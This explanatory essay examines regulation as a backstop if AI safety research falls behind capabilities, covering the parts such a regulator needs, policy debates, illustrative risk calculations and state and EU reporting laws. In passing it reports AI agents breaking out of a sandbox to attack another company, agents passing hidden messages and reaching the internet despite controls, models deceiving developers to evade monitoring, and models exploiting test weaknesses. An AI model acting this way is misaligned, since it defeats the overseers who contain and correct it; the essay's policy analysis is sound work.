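# Regulation as a backstop if AI safety research falls behind AI capabilities

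## What a regulatory backstop is and what it must be able to do

A regulatory backstop for artificial intelligence (AI) is a regulator that can detect when AI has advanced beyond the available methods for making it safe, and can restrict it in time. It is needed because AI companies keep extending their systems' capabilities (what the systems can do, whether or not anyone wants them to), and there is no guarantee that safety research will keep up. Safety research is the technical work of making AI systems do what people intend and checking that they do.

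*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 paper in *Science* by Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues, puts the share of AI publications that deal with safety at 1 to 3 percent. It also points out that a company can get a more capable model by training a bigger one with more computing power ("compute"), but more compute will not by itself show anyone how the model works inside or stop it from exploiting weaknesses in its tests. Some of these problems may need breakthroughs, and Bengio and his colleagues did not know whether technical work could solve them in time.

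Spending more on safety research helps only if the research is productive, and Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much protection a month of it provides. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works through a scenario in which a government promises to cap the monthly risk of a catastrophe and to delay development by no more than a year, so that a rival country cannot take the lead. Without protection, the most advanced model in the scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. If a company puts all its compute into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the whole job takes about 17 of the 30 months available. If the research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can meet both commitments. Gan took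 the inputs from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the figures are not a forecast, but they show how much depends on the productivity of safety research, which a regulator will not know when it writes its rules.

A regulator that steps in after safety research has fallen behind may fail, and its chances of success depend heavily on what it prepared beforehand. This last defence resembles the saving throw in tabletop role-playing games. When a poison or spell threatens a character, the player rolls dice, and a good enough result cancels or reduces the harm. The result needed depends on the character's constitution, experience and equipment, which the player has built up earlier in the game.

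### How a backstop differs from ordinary regulation

Ordinary safety regulation tries to make a product safe. A regulator sets a standard, and an inspector checks that the manufacturer meets it. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, publish safety policies that follow the same pattern and list the tests they will run and the safeguards they will add. According to *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026), such policies "implicitly assume that preventative measures will succeed".

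A regulatory backstop is for cases in which safeguards fail or nobody yet knows how to build them. Fines and compliance orders are of little use then, because the developer has no way to comply. The regulator must be able to hold the model back until somebody finds a way.

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, makes a similar distinction. Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, but wrote the piece in a personal capacity. He says safe development depends on three abilities: "safety progress", the ability to build each new level of capability safely; "risk evaluation", the ability to track and forecast the danger; and "capability restraint", the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. In these terms, a backstop is a government's ability to carry out risk evaluation and capability restraint when safety progress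 is too slow. Carlsmith calls the preparatory work "building the brakes".

The distinction is less sharp in practice, since one test can serve both purposes. A regulator that finds a dangerous capability before release may ask for a better safeguard, and if the developer has none to offer, the regulator can refuse the release based on the same finding.

A government can also stop a model without having a backstop. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how, on 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, one of which the company had released to the public three days earlier. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government was concerned about a method of getting around the safeguards. Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the method, and the public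 model returned worldwide on 1 July. The government did get the models taken offline, but Anthropic could fix the problem in under three weeks, and a backstop has to cope with problems for which no fix exists.

### The five parts and the institution

A regulator needs five things before it can do this:

- Information from developers. Officials must learn what companies are building and what has gone wrong; otherwise, as Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before the government knew that it existed.
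- Tests of models. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, and it can demonstrate a dangerous capability but, as Bengio and colleagues caution, cannot reliably rule one out.
- A rule for when to act. This is the trigger, the condition that obliges or permits the regulator to step in once a model or a developer meets it.
- Legal power to halt. The regulator must be able to enforce a stop to the training, release or use of a model, for a time or until the developer meets a condition; Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven.
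- Reach over everyone who matters. A halt that binds one company or one country leaves others free to go on, and a model that took 10,000 or more specialised chips to train can run on a few of them, wherever somebody has a copy.

The institution that runs the backstop needs staff who understand the technology, money to pay them, and enough independence to act against a powerful company or to decline to act when a politician wants it to.

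The parts depend on one another. A trigger based on a dangerous capability is useless if no test can detect that capability, and a test is useless if the developer doesn't have to hand over the model. An incident in July 2026, which Perez also recounts, shows how easily a regulator could have one part but lack another it needs. During an internal test, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of their closed environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. If a regulator with full power to halt had received only Hugging Face's report, it would not have known which company to order to stop.

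Progress on the parts of a backstop has also been uneven. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which compares governance efforts by governments, companies and researchers, found that technical evaluation and compliance checks were relatively weak, and that incident reporting, emergency response and warnings to other countries also lagged. A country can do without most of these while prevention works, but it needs them for a backstop.

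### Where the idea came from

Long before current AI systems, scholars of regulation used the term "pacing problem" for the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. The familiar result is a law that comes too late, but a law passed in a hurry can also quickly become outdated. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which covered home taping and became mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed because of the personal computer. Its AI example is SB 1047, a California bill vetoed by the governor in 2024 that would have applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

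Two features of AI make the problem worse. Developers may not know at first what a new model can do, so legislators cannot simply ask them. Officials also learn what developers do know only much later. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) gives this information advantage and the speed of change as reasons why regulation, taxes and subsidies may not be enough.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), written by a group that included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics, gives three reasons why the most capable models are hard to regulate. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent the misuse of a model once it is in wide use, and models can spread quickly to people who remove the safeguards. The paper proposes a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what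 developers are doing, and a means of enforcing the standards. An authority could have the power to punish violations, or companies could need a licence before releasing a model or even developing one.

Most of that scheme is preventive. It supplies information and some legal power, and it allows for a risk assessment ending in a decision not to release. It gives less detail on what happens if nobody can meet the standards.

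Bengio and colleagues addressed that case directly in a paper that circulated in 2023 and appeared in *Science* in May 2024. They asked companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use, and they also planned for the possibility that this would not be enough. They proposed strict rules that would take effect automatically when AI reaches set capability milestones, and relax if progress slows. Developers would have to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For systems that might escape human control, governments should be ready to halt development and deployment "until adequate protections are ready". Bengio and colleagues advised building these powers now. Their proposal includes all five parts of a backstop, but only in outline, with little on how a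 government could enforce a halt beyond its borders.

The same reasoning appeared in less formal writing. The forum post *Given we're not on track to control fully autonomous systems* argues that if research on making AI pursue its developers' intended goals does not catch up with capabilities, people should delay the most advanced systems, probably through regulation and agreements between countries.

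By 2026 the discussion had moved from whether governments need such powers to how they could keep the option of acquiring them. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examined how governments could lose that option. Chips may spread to places where no one can track them, better methods may let developers train dangerous models with less compute, and a company may release a dangerous model that nobody can recall. He advises governments to track chips and capabilities early, because there will be no clear signal when restraint stops being possible.

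Calls for restraint then came from inside the industry. Perez reports that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies asked for an international capacity to pace the automation of AI research. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, proposed placing evaluators inside the companies and agreeing on checkpoints for capabilities, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the plan the same day. Perez objects that proposals about pace leave open who may stop a system that is already running. Some American politicians have begun to address that question. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) lists several plans, including one by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran to make the largest developers keep a working off switch for their most powerful models. Another, from a report that experts wrote for Governor Gavin Newsom of California,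 would let the state order the shutdown of a dangerous model.

### The main positions

Writers who accept that AI may become very powerful disagree about what governments should do in the meantime. Libertarians such as Adam Thierer would leave AI to the market, with the government enforcing existing laws and encouraging voluntary standards. Winter and Bullock would have governments spend heavily on information, expertise and flexible legal powers, while holding off on rules that slow innovation. Others would require proof of safety first, as drug licensing does, and Bengio and colleagues favor a version of this for only the most powerful systems. MIRI's *Summary* of its report *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* calls for an international "off switch" (the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects everywhere), probably followed by a long halt.

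The disagreement is largely about what should happen while the evidence is incomplete. The market view lets development continue until somebody shows harm, while a licensing rule makes it wait until the developer shows safety. Winter and Bullock reject both defaults. They object to the market view on the grounds that nobody would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons, and that governments will eventually regulate a technology of comparable military importance and will do it badly if they are unprepared. They also argue that a strict demand for proof of safety would prohibit advanced AI for the foreseeable future and ignore the harm that regulation itself can do.

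Winter and Bullock also oppose a treaty banning frontier development, whereas MIRI ultimately wants something close to one. They and MIRI agree more about the next step. MIRI regards a global halt as the only sufficient response, but says that if a halt is not politically feasible, governments should start by building the means to carry one out. Much of what Winter and Bullock recommend, above all better information about frontier models, would serve that purpose too. They disagree with MIRI about the rest of its programme, which includes close control of chips and limits on publishing research.

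Carlsmith raises doubts about restraining AI development that apply even to a government that only wants the option to do so. Officials can count chips far more easily than they can monitor new algorithms, so any compute that escapes control becomes more powerful as methods improve. International restraint could also concentrate power in a few hands or let authoritarian states gain ground. He still supports building the ability to restrain development, and thinks the case for having that option is much stronger than the case for any particular way of using it.

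A different objection is that the word "backstop" understates how much regulation is needed. The forum post *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* argues that making one powerful system safe would not protect anyone from an unsafe one built by another developer. On that view, regulation has to last even if safety research succeeds. The argument is strong wherever dangerous models are cheap to build or copy. It bears most on the fifth part, reach, because even if a regulator could stop watching the leading companies once they had solved their own safety problems, it would still have to watch every other developer.

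## Why build the capacity before it is needed

The fullest case for preparing early is the essay *Radical Optionality*, which Winter and Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI published in April 2026. "Optionality" means keeping future choices open by building the ability to act without yet deciding to act. Before imposing any strict rules, governments would collect reports from companies, protect whistleblowers, test models, help laboratories guard their secrets and hire experts, so that they could regulate competently if needed. The plan is "radical" because its proponents would devote almost unlimited money, effort and political capital to it.

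The argument has four premises:

- There is a real possibility that somebody will develop "transformative AI" within ten years, meaning AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how best to manage them.
- A technology of that importance, with both civilian and military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
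- The institutions that could provide the oversight take years to build, so governments cannot wait until the technology arrives.

### How well the premises hold up

Winter and Bullock leave the first premise to a separate debate. In a shorter version of the argument from July 2026, Bullock (2026) assumes only some chance, even a small one, of transformative AI in the next 15 years or so. This weaker premise suits the argument better, because people insure against events they think unlikely. If AI progress levels off, most of the preparations will be redundant, but the public will have lost fairly little money.

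Uncertainty, the second premise, counts against detailed rules because they can soon stop being useful, as the Audio Home Recording Act did. The essay contrasts the Act with the early internet, which the same government mostly left alone, with better results. A bad rule can also be hard to remove once companies and officials have organised themselves around it. But uncertainty also makes preparation harder, because officials who do not know what form the danger will take cannot be sure which tests or powers they will need. Winter and Bullock concede that some prediction is unavoidable, and they try to minimise it by choosing things that would help in many different futures, such as skilled staff and channels for information.

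Even a law meant to be flexible can lock in the wrong choice. The European Union's AI Act leaves much of the work of defining which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to a regulator, the European AI Office. But the statute itself attaches legal duties to models rather than to the companies that make them, so it is often unclear whether a company that modifies an existing model has made a new one and taken on all the duties that follow.

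Events in the United States soon tested the third premise, that oversight is inevitable. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026), the Trump administration set out in January 2025 to strip oversight away. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* recounts that in 2026 the administration briefly considered licensing the most powerful models, then settled on an executive order on 2 June. The order made testing before release voluntary. The same day, Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics warned in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that voluntary review could still turn into gatekeeping.

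Ten days later, the government imposed export controls that took Anthropic's models offline. It acted on a warning from Amazon and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). By the end of the month, OpenAI had apparently limited its GPT 5.6 model to a small set of American companies at the government's request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the result as a de facto licensing regime, and the left-leaning Center for American Progress later reached a similar conclusion.

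An administration that disliked regulation had thus intervened forcefully within weeks of choosing not to, and in the way that Winter and Bullock had feared from an unprepared government. The R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* (2026) reports that Thierer, the best-known defender of the market view, and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute complained that "arbitrary, unexplained" export controls would make companies delay new models. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* quotes Representative Lori Trahan, who complained instead that no federal agency has clear authority to step in when something goes wrong.

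Governments seem likely to intervene in AI somehow, but it is much less certain that they will build a proper institution to oversee it. OpenAI asked for one in June. Its plan would strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models, and override state laws. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) describes the plan in detail. In November, Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, saw interest in stricter rules among members of the new Congress but noted that any bill would have to survive the veto of a president who wants light regulation.

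The fourth premise, that institutions take years to build, is the easiest to support. A government has to recruit scarce experts, arrange secure testing and draft legal powers that courts will uphold. Legislation is also slow, and in 2023 the US Congress passed only 27 bills that became law. Money helps but does not remove the delay. Britain gives its AI Security Institute about ten times what CAISI receives, and Winter and Bullock still consider that far too little.

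This premise is in some tension with the first. If transformative AI arrives in two years and a competent regulator takes five to build, the regulator will come too late. A reader of the newsletter Import AI, commenting on the essay, doubted that auditors and whistleblower channels could be ready before automation had gone too far. If the technology is thirty years away, governments could start later and know more. Early preparation helps most between these extremes. Since nobody knows the date, starting now is safer, and a half-built regulator that already receives reports and employs some experts is better than none.

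### Is a 95 percent chance of waste acceptable?

Winter and Bullock write that even if there were a 95 percent chance that the money for a given measure was wasted, a 5 percent chance of "some positive impact" on such an important invention would justify the cost "a thousand times over in expectation".

Suppose a measure costs $100 million and has a 5 percent chance of success. It breaks even if success is worth $2 billion. For the expected benefit to be a thousand times the cost, success would have to be worth $2 trillion. That might be small compared with the value of a second industrial revolution, but it is a lot to credit to one reporting rule or hiring programme, and "some positive impact" could be worth far less. The argument depends only on the measure breaking even, and the $2 billion figure is easier to defend.

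The claim also assumes that a failed measure does nothing, but such a measure might do harm, for example by driving good researchers abroad or giving officials a power that they abuse. If it had a 5 percent chance of doing $2 trillion of harm, the expected gain would vanish, however little the measure cost. Winter and Bullock recognize this and tell governments to be wary of counterproductive interventions but not to worry about the cost. Their claim is therefore a good answer to the objection that a regulator is too expensive, but it doesn't address the objection that a regulator is dangerous.

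This test is so generous that almost any plausible measure passes it, so it also doesn't help a government choose among them. Legislators' time and the supply of experts are limited, and two measures that both look worth a thousand times their cost may still compete for the same people.

### Objections from the market side

Thierer's alternative is "permissionless innovation", which lets people build and sell new technology without asking first. In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, he calls the precautionary approach "mother, may I". According to the R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, he thinks experiments should go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and targeted laws should deal with particular abuses.

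Winter and Bullock accept much of the history behind Thierer's view. They think that overregulation of nuclear power probably cost hundreds of thousands of lives, because people kept breathing air pollution that cheap nuclear energy could have prevented. But they reply that his position depends on doubting how powerful AI will become, and that if AI becomes as important as nuclear weapons, waiting until the military danger is evident will leave no time to prepare.

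This reply is a stronger argument against government inaction than against the worry that preparation leads to control. The essay itself says that regulators with a hammer might "hallucinate nails". Bullock says he cannot rule out abuse, but he expects companies to gain too, because if AI's progress causes a surge in public demand for regulation, they would be better off with a government that can regulate precisely. The essay adds that reporting rules, evaluations and better hiring do not lend themselves to abuse. Import AI, whose author works at Anthropic and agrees with all the recommendations, doubts this, because a determined government can take a power much further than its drafters intended.

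The politics of 2026 gives the worry some support. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, pause advanced AI development indefinitely and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. In the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), Thierer and Nicholas Thielman attack the bill as an unprecedented expansion of state power and point to the $10.3 trillion that the AI industry is projected to invest between 2025 and 2032. Winter and Bullock would build the department's expertise without ordering the pause. The bill does both, and legislators may well prefer that because a ban is easier to campaign for than the option to impose one later.

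### Objections from the precautionary side

Other critics think that radical optionality does too little. They can argue that if a government must prepare before the danger is clear, it should also restrict AI before then, because once the danger is clear it may be too late to recall a model. Some add that extinction would be an infinite loss, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit, however likely.

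Winter and Bullock answer that the benefits could be just as large, because advanced AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic that would otherwise have happened. Given this uncertainty, they rely on the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually done more good than harm. The first point is fair, and it undermines any argument that multiplies the probability of catastrophe by an infinite loss. The rule of thumb is weaker evidence, because if a technology had wiped everyone out, no one would be here to observe it.

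They also doubt that restrictions in democracies would reduce the danger while authoritarian states carried on. Carlsmith uses a simple example to show why this depends on what each side expects the other to do. Suppose a country faces a 50 percent risk of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If the rival is racing, the country has reason to race too. If the rival is holding back, racing raises the country's own risk of extinction by 40 percentage points, and winning may not be worth that. Restraint can then last without either side acting against its interests, provided that both believe in the danger; a government that doesn't will race anyway. The doubt is a good objection to one country holding back alone, but a weaker one to restraint that rivals agree on.

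Winter and Bullock also offer a reply that doesn't depend on agreement about risk. They argue that people who want a treaty against frontier AI should support their measures in the meantime, because the measures have a realistic chance in the near future and a treaty does not. This is a persuasive case for building the capacity, but it doesn't settle when a government should start using it, and the two sides still disagree about that.

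### Does regulation matter more than safety research?

*AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*, the forum post that argues for keeping regulation even if safety research succeeds, goes further than either side. It argues that regulation that kept dangerous AI out of everyone's hands would keep humanity safe even if nobody ever solved alignment. "Alignment" is the part of safety research that tries to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Some researchers once hoped that the first aligned system would protect everyone from unaligned ones through a "pivotal act", such as destroying the chips a rival would need, but the leading laboratories are apparently not planning one. Regulation must therefore keep dangerous AI away from everyone outside those laboratories. If it can do that, it can also keep dangerous AI away from the laboratories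 themselves.

The weak point is that the regulation would have to work everywhere for as long as the danger lasted. One commenter objected that permanent enforcement would require a society more stable than any state has ever been, and might keep a bad government in power forever. Another argued that aligned AI with a head start could provide a defence by finding software flaws before attackers did and building barriers against biological weapons, so a lasting ban would be necessary only if alignment had failed. This commenter also thought research showing how large the danger is might be the best way to win support for regulation. The post's author replied that the public finds it harder to believe that AI will be powerful than that it will have bad intentions, and would refuse to let even an aligned system become so powerful.

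Carlsmith wants governments to be able to restrain AI, but he disagrees with people who would almost entirely give up technical safety work. He doubts that restraint could last for decades, because so many people might develop AI unsafely and research on algorithms is hard to police. He sees restraint mainly as a way to give safety researchers time.

Another argument is that safety research may make matters worse unless regulation requires every company to use it. Cautious companies slow down when they adopt each new safeguard, so reckless companies that skip it get ahead. They then attract more investment and use their better models to help develop the next ones, until the least careful company is in the lead.

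Expensive precautions, such as delaying a release to run more tests, could put a company behind its competitors. Methods that also improve the product are less likely to do so, and companies adopted training on human ratings partly because it makes models easier to use. The leading laboratories have also stayed close to one another in capability despite their different attitudes to safety. Still, if safety research falls behind capabilities, the main precaution left will be to wait, and few companies will do that while their competitors carry on.

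### A halt and alignment as separate ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity could survive extremely powerful AI, with a place for both regulation and safety research. Scientific barriers might prevent anyone from building it. Humanity might ban the research needed to build it (a "cultural plateau"). The systems might have goals that give them no reason to destroy humanity (alignment). Or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that do have such a reason (oversight). Each is a layer of protection, and humanity survives if any one of them holds.

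Cappelen and colleagues estimate the chance of destruction by multiplying the chances that each layer fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. One of their imaginary forecasters gives scientific barriers a 10 percent chance of success, a ban 20 percent, alignment 50 percent and oversight 40 percent. The chance of destruction is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21.6 percent. With no chance of a ban it would be 27 percent, so the ban removes 5.4 percentage points of risk. For a pessimist who gives every layer a 10 percent chance, the ban lowers the risk from 72.9 to 65.6 percent, or by 7.3 points. The ban removes more risk in the pessimist's estimate, even though it is half as likely to succeed, because the other layers are more likely to fail.

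The layers don't have to be independent for the multiplication to work, but each estimate has to assume that the earlier layers have failed. For a backstop, the relevant estimate is how likely a halt is to work when alignment has failed. A halt may be unusually difficult then, because the regulator's tests depend on the same understanding of models that safety researchers lack. But it may also be easier than usual if failures frighten governments into acting.

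Cappelen and colleagues regard accidents as one of the more likely routes to a ban, and conclude that safety research that prevents small disasters may make a ban less likely. In their example, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Nobody is alarmed enough to ban further work, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the technology and destroys humanity. They suggest that safety advocates should learn to use accidents, or near-accidents, to win support for restrictions. A regulator built in advance could reduce the need for an accident, since it could act on a failed test or a near-accident without waiting for a disaster, provided that the law accepted such evidence.

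The ban that Cappelen and colleagues discuss is much harder to achieve than a backstop's temporary halt. It has to hold for thousands of years, against countries and companies that would profit from breaking it. They point out that car accidents kill over a million people a year, yet no one has banned cars. A halt doesn't protect anyone permanently, so it is useful only if alignment or oversight succeeds afterwards.

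### An illustrative calculation

A rough calculation shows how these arguments fit together. All the figures in it are invented for illustration. The value of a backstop is:

(chance that safety research fails) × (chance that the backstop then works) × (loss averted) − cost − expected harm from misuse

Safety research "fails" here if a catastrophe would follow unless someone stepped in. The backstop works only if all five of its parts do. If each part works 80 percent of the time, the backstop works about 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵). If testing works only 40 percent of the time when safety research has failed, that figure drops to about 16 percent.

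Suppose a catastrophe is a loss of 100, safety research has a 10 percent chance of failing, and the backstop costs 0.1. The expected harm from misuse, which includes both deliberate abuse and halting a harmless model, is 1. The table varies these assumptions a few at a time.

| Case | Safety research fails | Backstop works | Cost | Harm from misuse | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% | 33% | 0.1 | 1 | +2.2 |
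| Cost doubles | 10% | 33% | 0.2 | 1 | +2.1 |
| Weak testing | 10% | 16% | 0.1 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Weak testing, misuse doubles | 10% | 16% | 0.1 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Safety research rarely fails | 1% | 33% | 0.1 | 1 | −0.8 |
| Every part works 95% of the time | 10% | 77% | 0.1 | 1 | +6.6 |

Doubling the cost hardly matters, so the claim about 95 percent waste is partly sound, but the chance that safety research fails matters a great deal. The backstop is worth having if that chance is above about 3.4 percent in the starting case, or above 6.7 percent with weak testing. The risk of misuse matters as much, because a government can abuse its powers whether or not safety research fails, while the backstop helps only if it does. People who agree on the arithmetic can therefore still disagree about whether to build the backstop, because they differ on how likely failure is and how far governments can be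 trusted.

The calculation also helps show what to build first. Raising the weak test from 40 to 80 percent doubles the chance that the backstop works, whereas making one of the other parts perfect increases it by only a quarter. The 33 percent estimate may be too low. It assumes that each part still has only an 80 percent chance of working when the others have worked, but parts that rely on the same skilled staff will tend to succeed or fail together. If all the parts always succeeded or failed together, the backstop would work 80 percent of the time.

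Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their programme because governments might abuse them. Suppose this cuts the chance of having adequate legal power from 80 to 20 percent, and the harm from misuse from 1 to 0.1. In the starting case, the net value falls from 2.2 to 0.6, so the omission is a mistake. If testing is weak and the harm from misuse is doubled, the same proportional cuts raise the net value from −0.5 to about +0.1. A government that people have reason to distrust, and whose tests often miss the danger, therefore does better to gather information without adopting the stronger powers.

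The formula leaves out the harm done by a justified halt. If safe superintelligence could cure diseases and prevent wars, each year of delay means deaths it could have prevented. Carlsmith estimates that about 0.75 percent of people die each year and puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1 percent. Even if superintelligence removed both risks, another year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks yearly reductions of that size are quite achievable for several years, though perhaps not for decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, counting only the interests of people alive today, concludes that the delay should last a few years at most. Both results depend on how fast the risk falls during the halt, so safety research has to continue.

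## What companies must tell the government

A regulatory backstop starts with information, which the government can get from companies' published safety policies, confidential reports, incident reports, whistleblowers and outside auditors. California and the European Union already have laws on most of these, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. The US federal government has no such law, although it once came close to adopting a rule.

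### The abandoned federal rule

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial supplies, to make companies report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent version. Each quarter, a company would have had to declare any training run of that size under way or planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions about safety tests, security and who held the model's weights (the learned parameters needed to run a copy), and the company would have had 30 days to answer.

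President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and the bureau never finalized the rule. Under the rule, officials could have learned about a large training run months before it began. California's law, which partly filled the gap, doesn't require companies to give this advance notice.

### Published policies and confidential summaries

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), it applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ operations. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue count as "large" and have extra duties.

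A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses catastrophic risks and protects its models from theft. It must review the framework every year, publish any changes within 30 days and issue a report on each new frontier model, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. It must not lie about catastrophic risks or about whether it follows its framework. A developer that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's yearly revenue.

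The company writes the framework, so it largely decides what the law will hold it to. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Publishing the framework had some value, since it let outsiders compare the company's conduct with its promises. But a company can use vague wording as a defence, and it can reduce its obligations by promising less. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development near certain danger points.

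Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This may be the most useful document in the Californian system for a backstop, because a company's most capable model is often one that only its own staff can use. However, the requirement covers only the assessments a developer actually makes. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that if a company has to report its risk assessments but the law sets no minimum standard for them, the company has a reason to skip them or do them badly. They also object that some state laws limit what officials may share from such assessments, so a warning about national security could stay in a state agency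 in Illinois.

The EU AI Act's safety duties begin at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach the EU threshold. A Code of Practice describes how companies can comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed its section on safety. Meta declined, so it must show that it complies in some other way.

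| Law | In effect | Incident reports | Other duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Within 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Published framework; summaries of risk from internal use |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Within 72 hours | More detailed framework; registration |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Same definition of an incident as California | Independent audit every year from 2028 |
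| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Notice of large models; follow-up reports on incidents |

The Paypers, a payments news site, reported in November 2026 that New York had already opened registration for developers. Even a basic list of developers helps, because a regulator without one may not know whom to ask.

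### What counts as an incident

California, New York and Illinois all use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". It has four categories:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
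- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to produce that behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The first three categories apply only after somebody has been harmed. A backstop is supposed to work before then, so reports of near misses are more useful. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) include near misses in their working definition of an AI incident, in line with safety research in other fields, but they found no agreed definition as of July 2025. The problem extends beyond the United States. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had reasonably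 stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

An incident report in California can also be very short. The statute, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, requires the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer may amend the report if it learns more, but doesn't have to.

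Signatories to the Code of Practice must report much more. They have two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. They must then send updates at least every four weeks until the problem is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The reports must cover the chain of events, the root cause and the corrective measures. A regulator can use this information to judge whether the danger is over, but could not do so from a date and a short statement.

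The public will see little of what California receives. The state's public records law does not cover incident reports, summaries of internal risk or whistleblowers' reports. Officials may pass incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, after considering trade secrets and security. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also produce a yearly report on incidents, with the details anonymised and combined. Some of this secrecy is justified, because companies will write more frankly if competitors and hackers cannot read their reports. But it also means outsiders can't tell whether a year with few reported incidents was safe.

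### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. AI agents running on the models found ways to leave messages for one another and reach the internet, although OpenAI had tried to prevent both. An internal team noticed in late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), but the leaders who dealt with the consequences in July did not yet understand how important the messages were.

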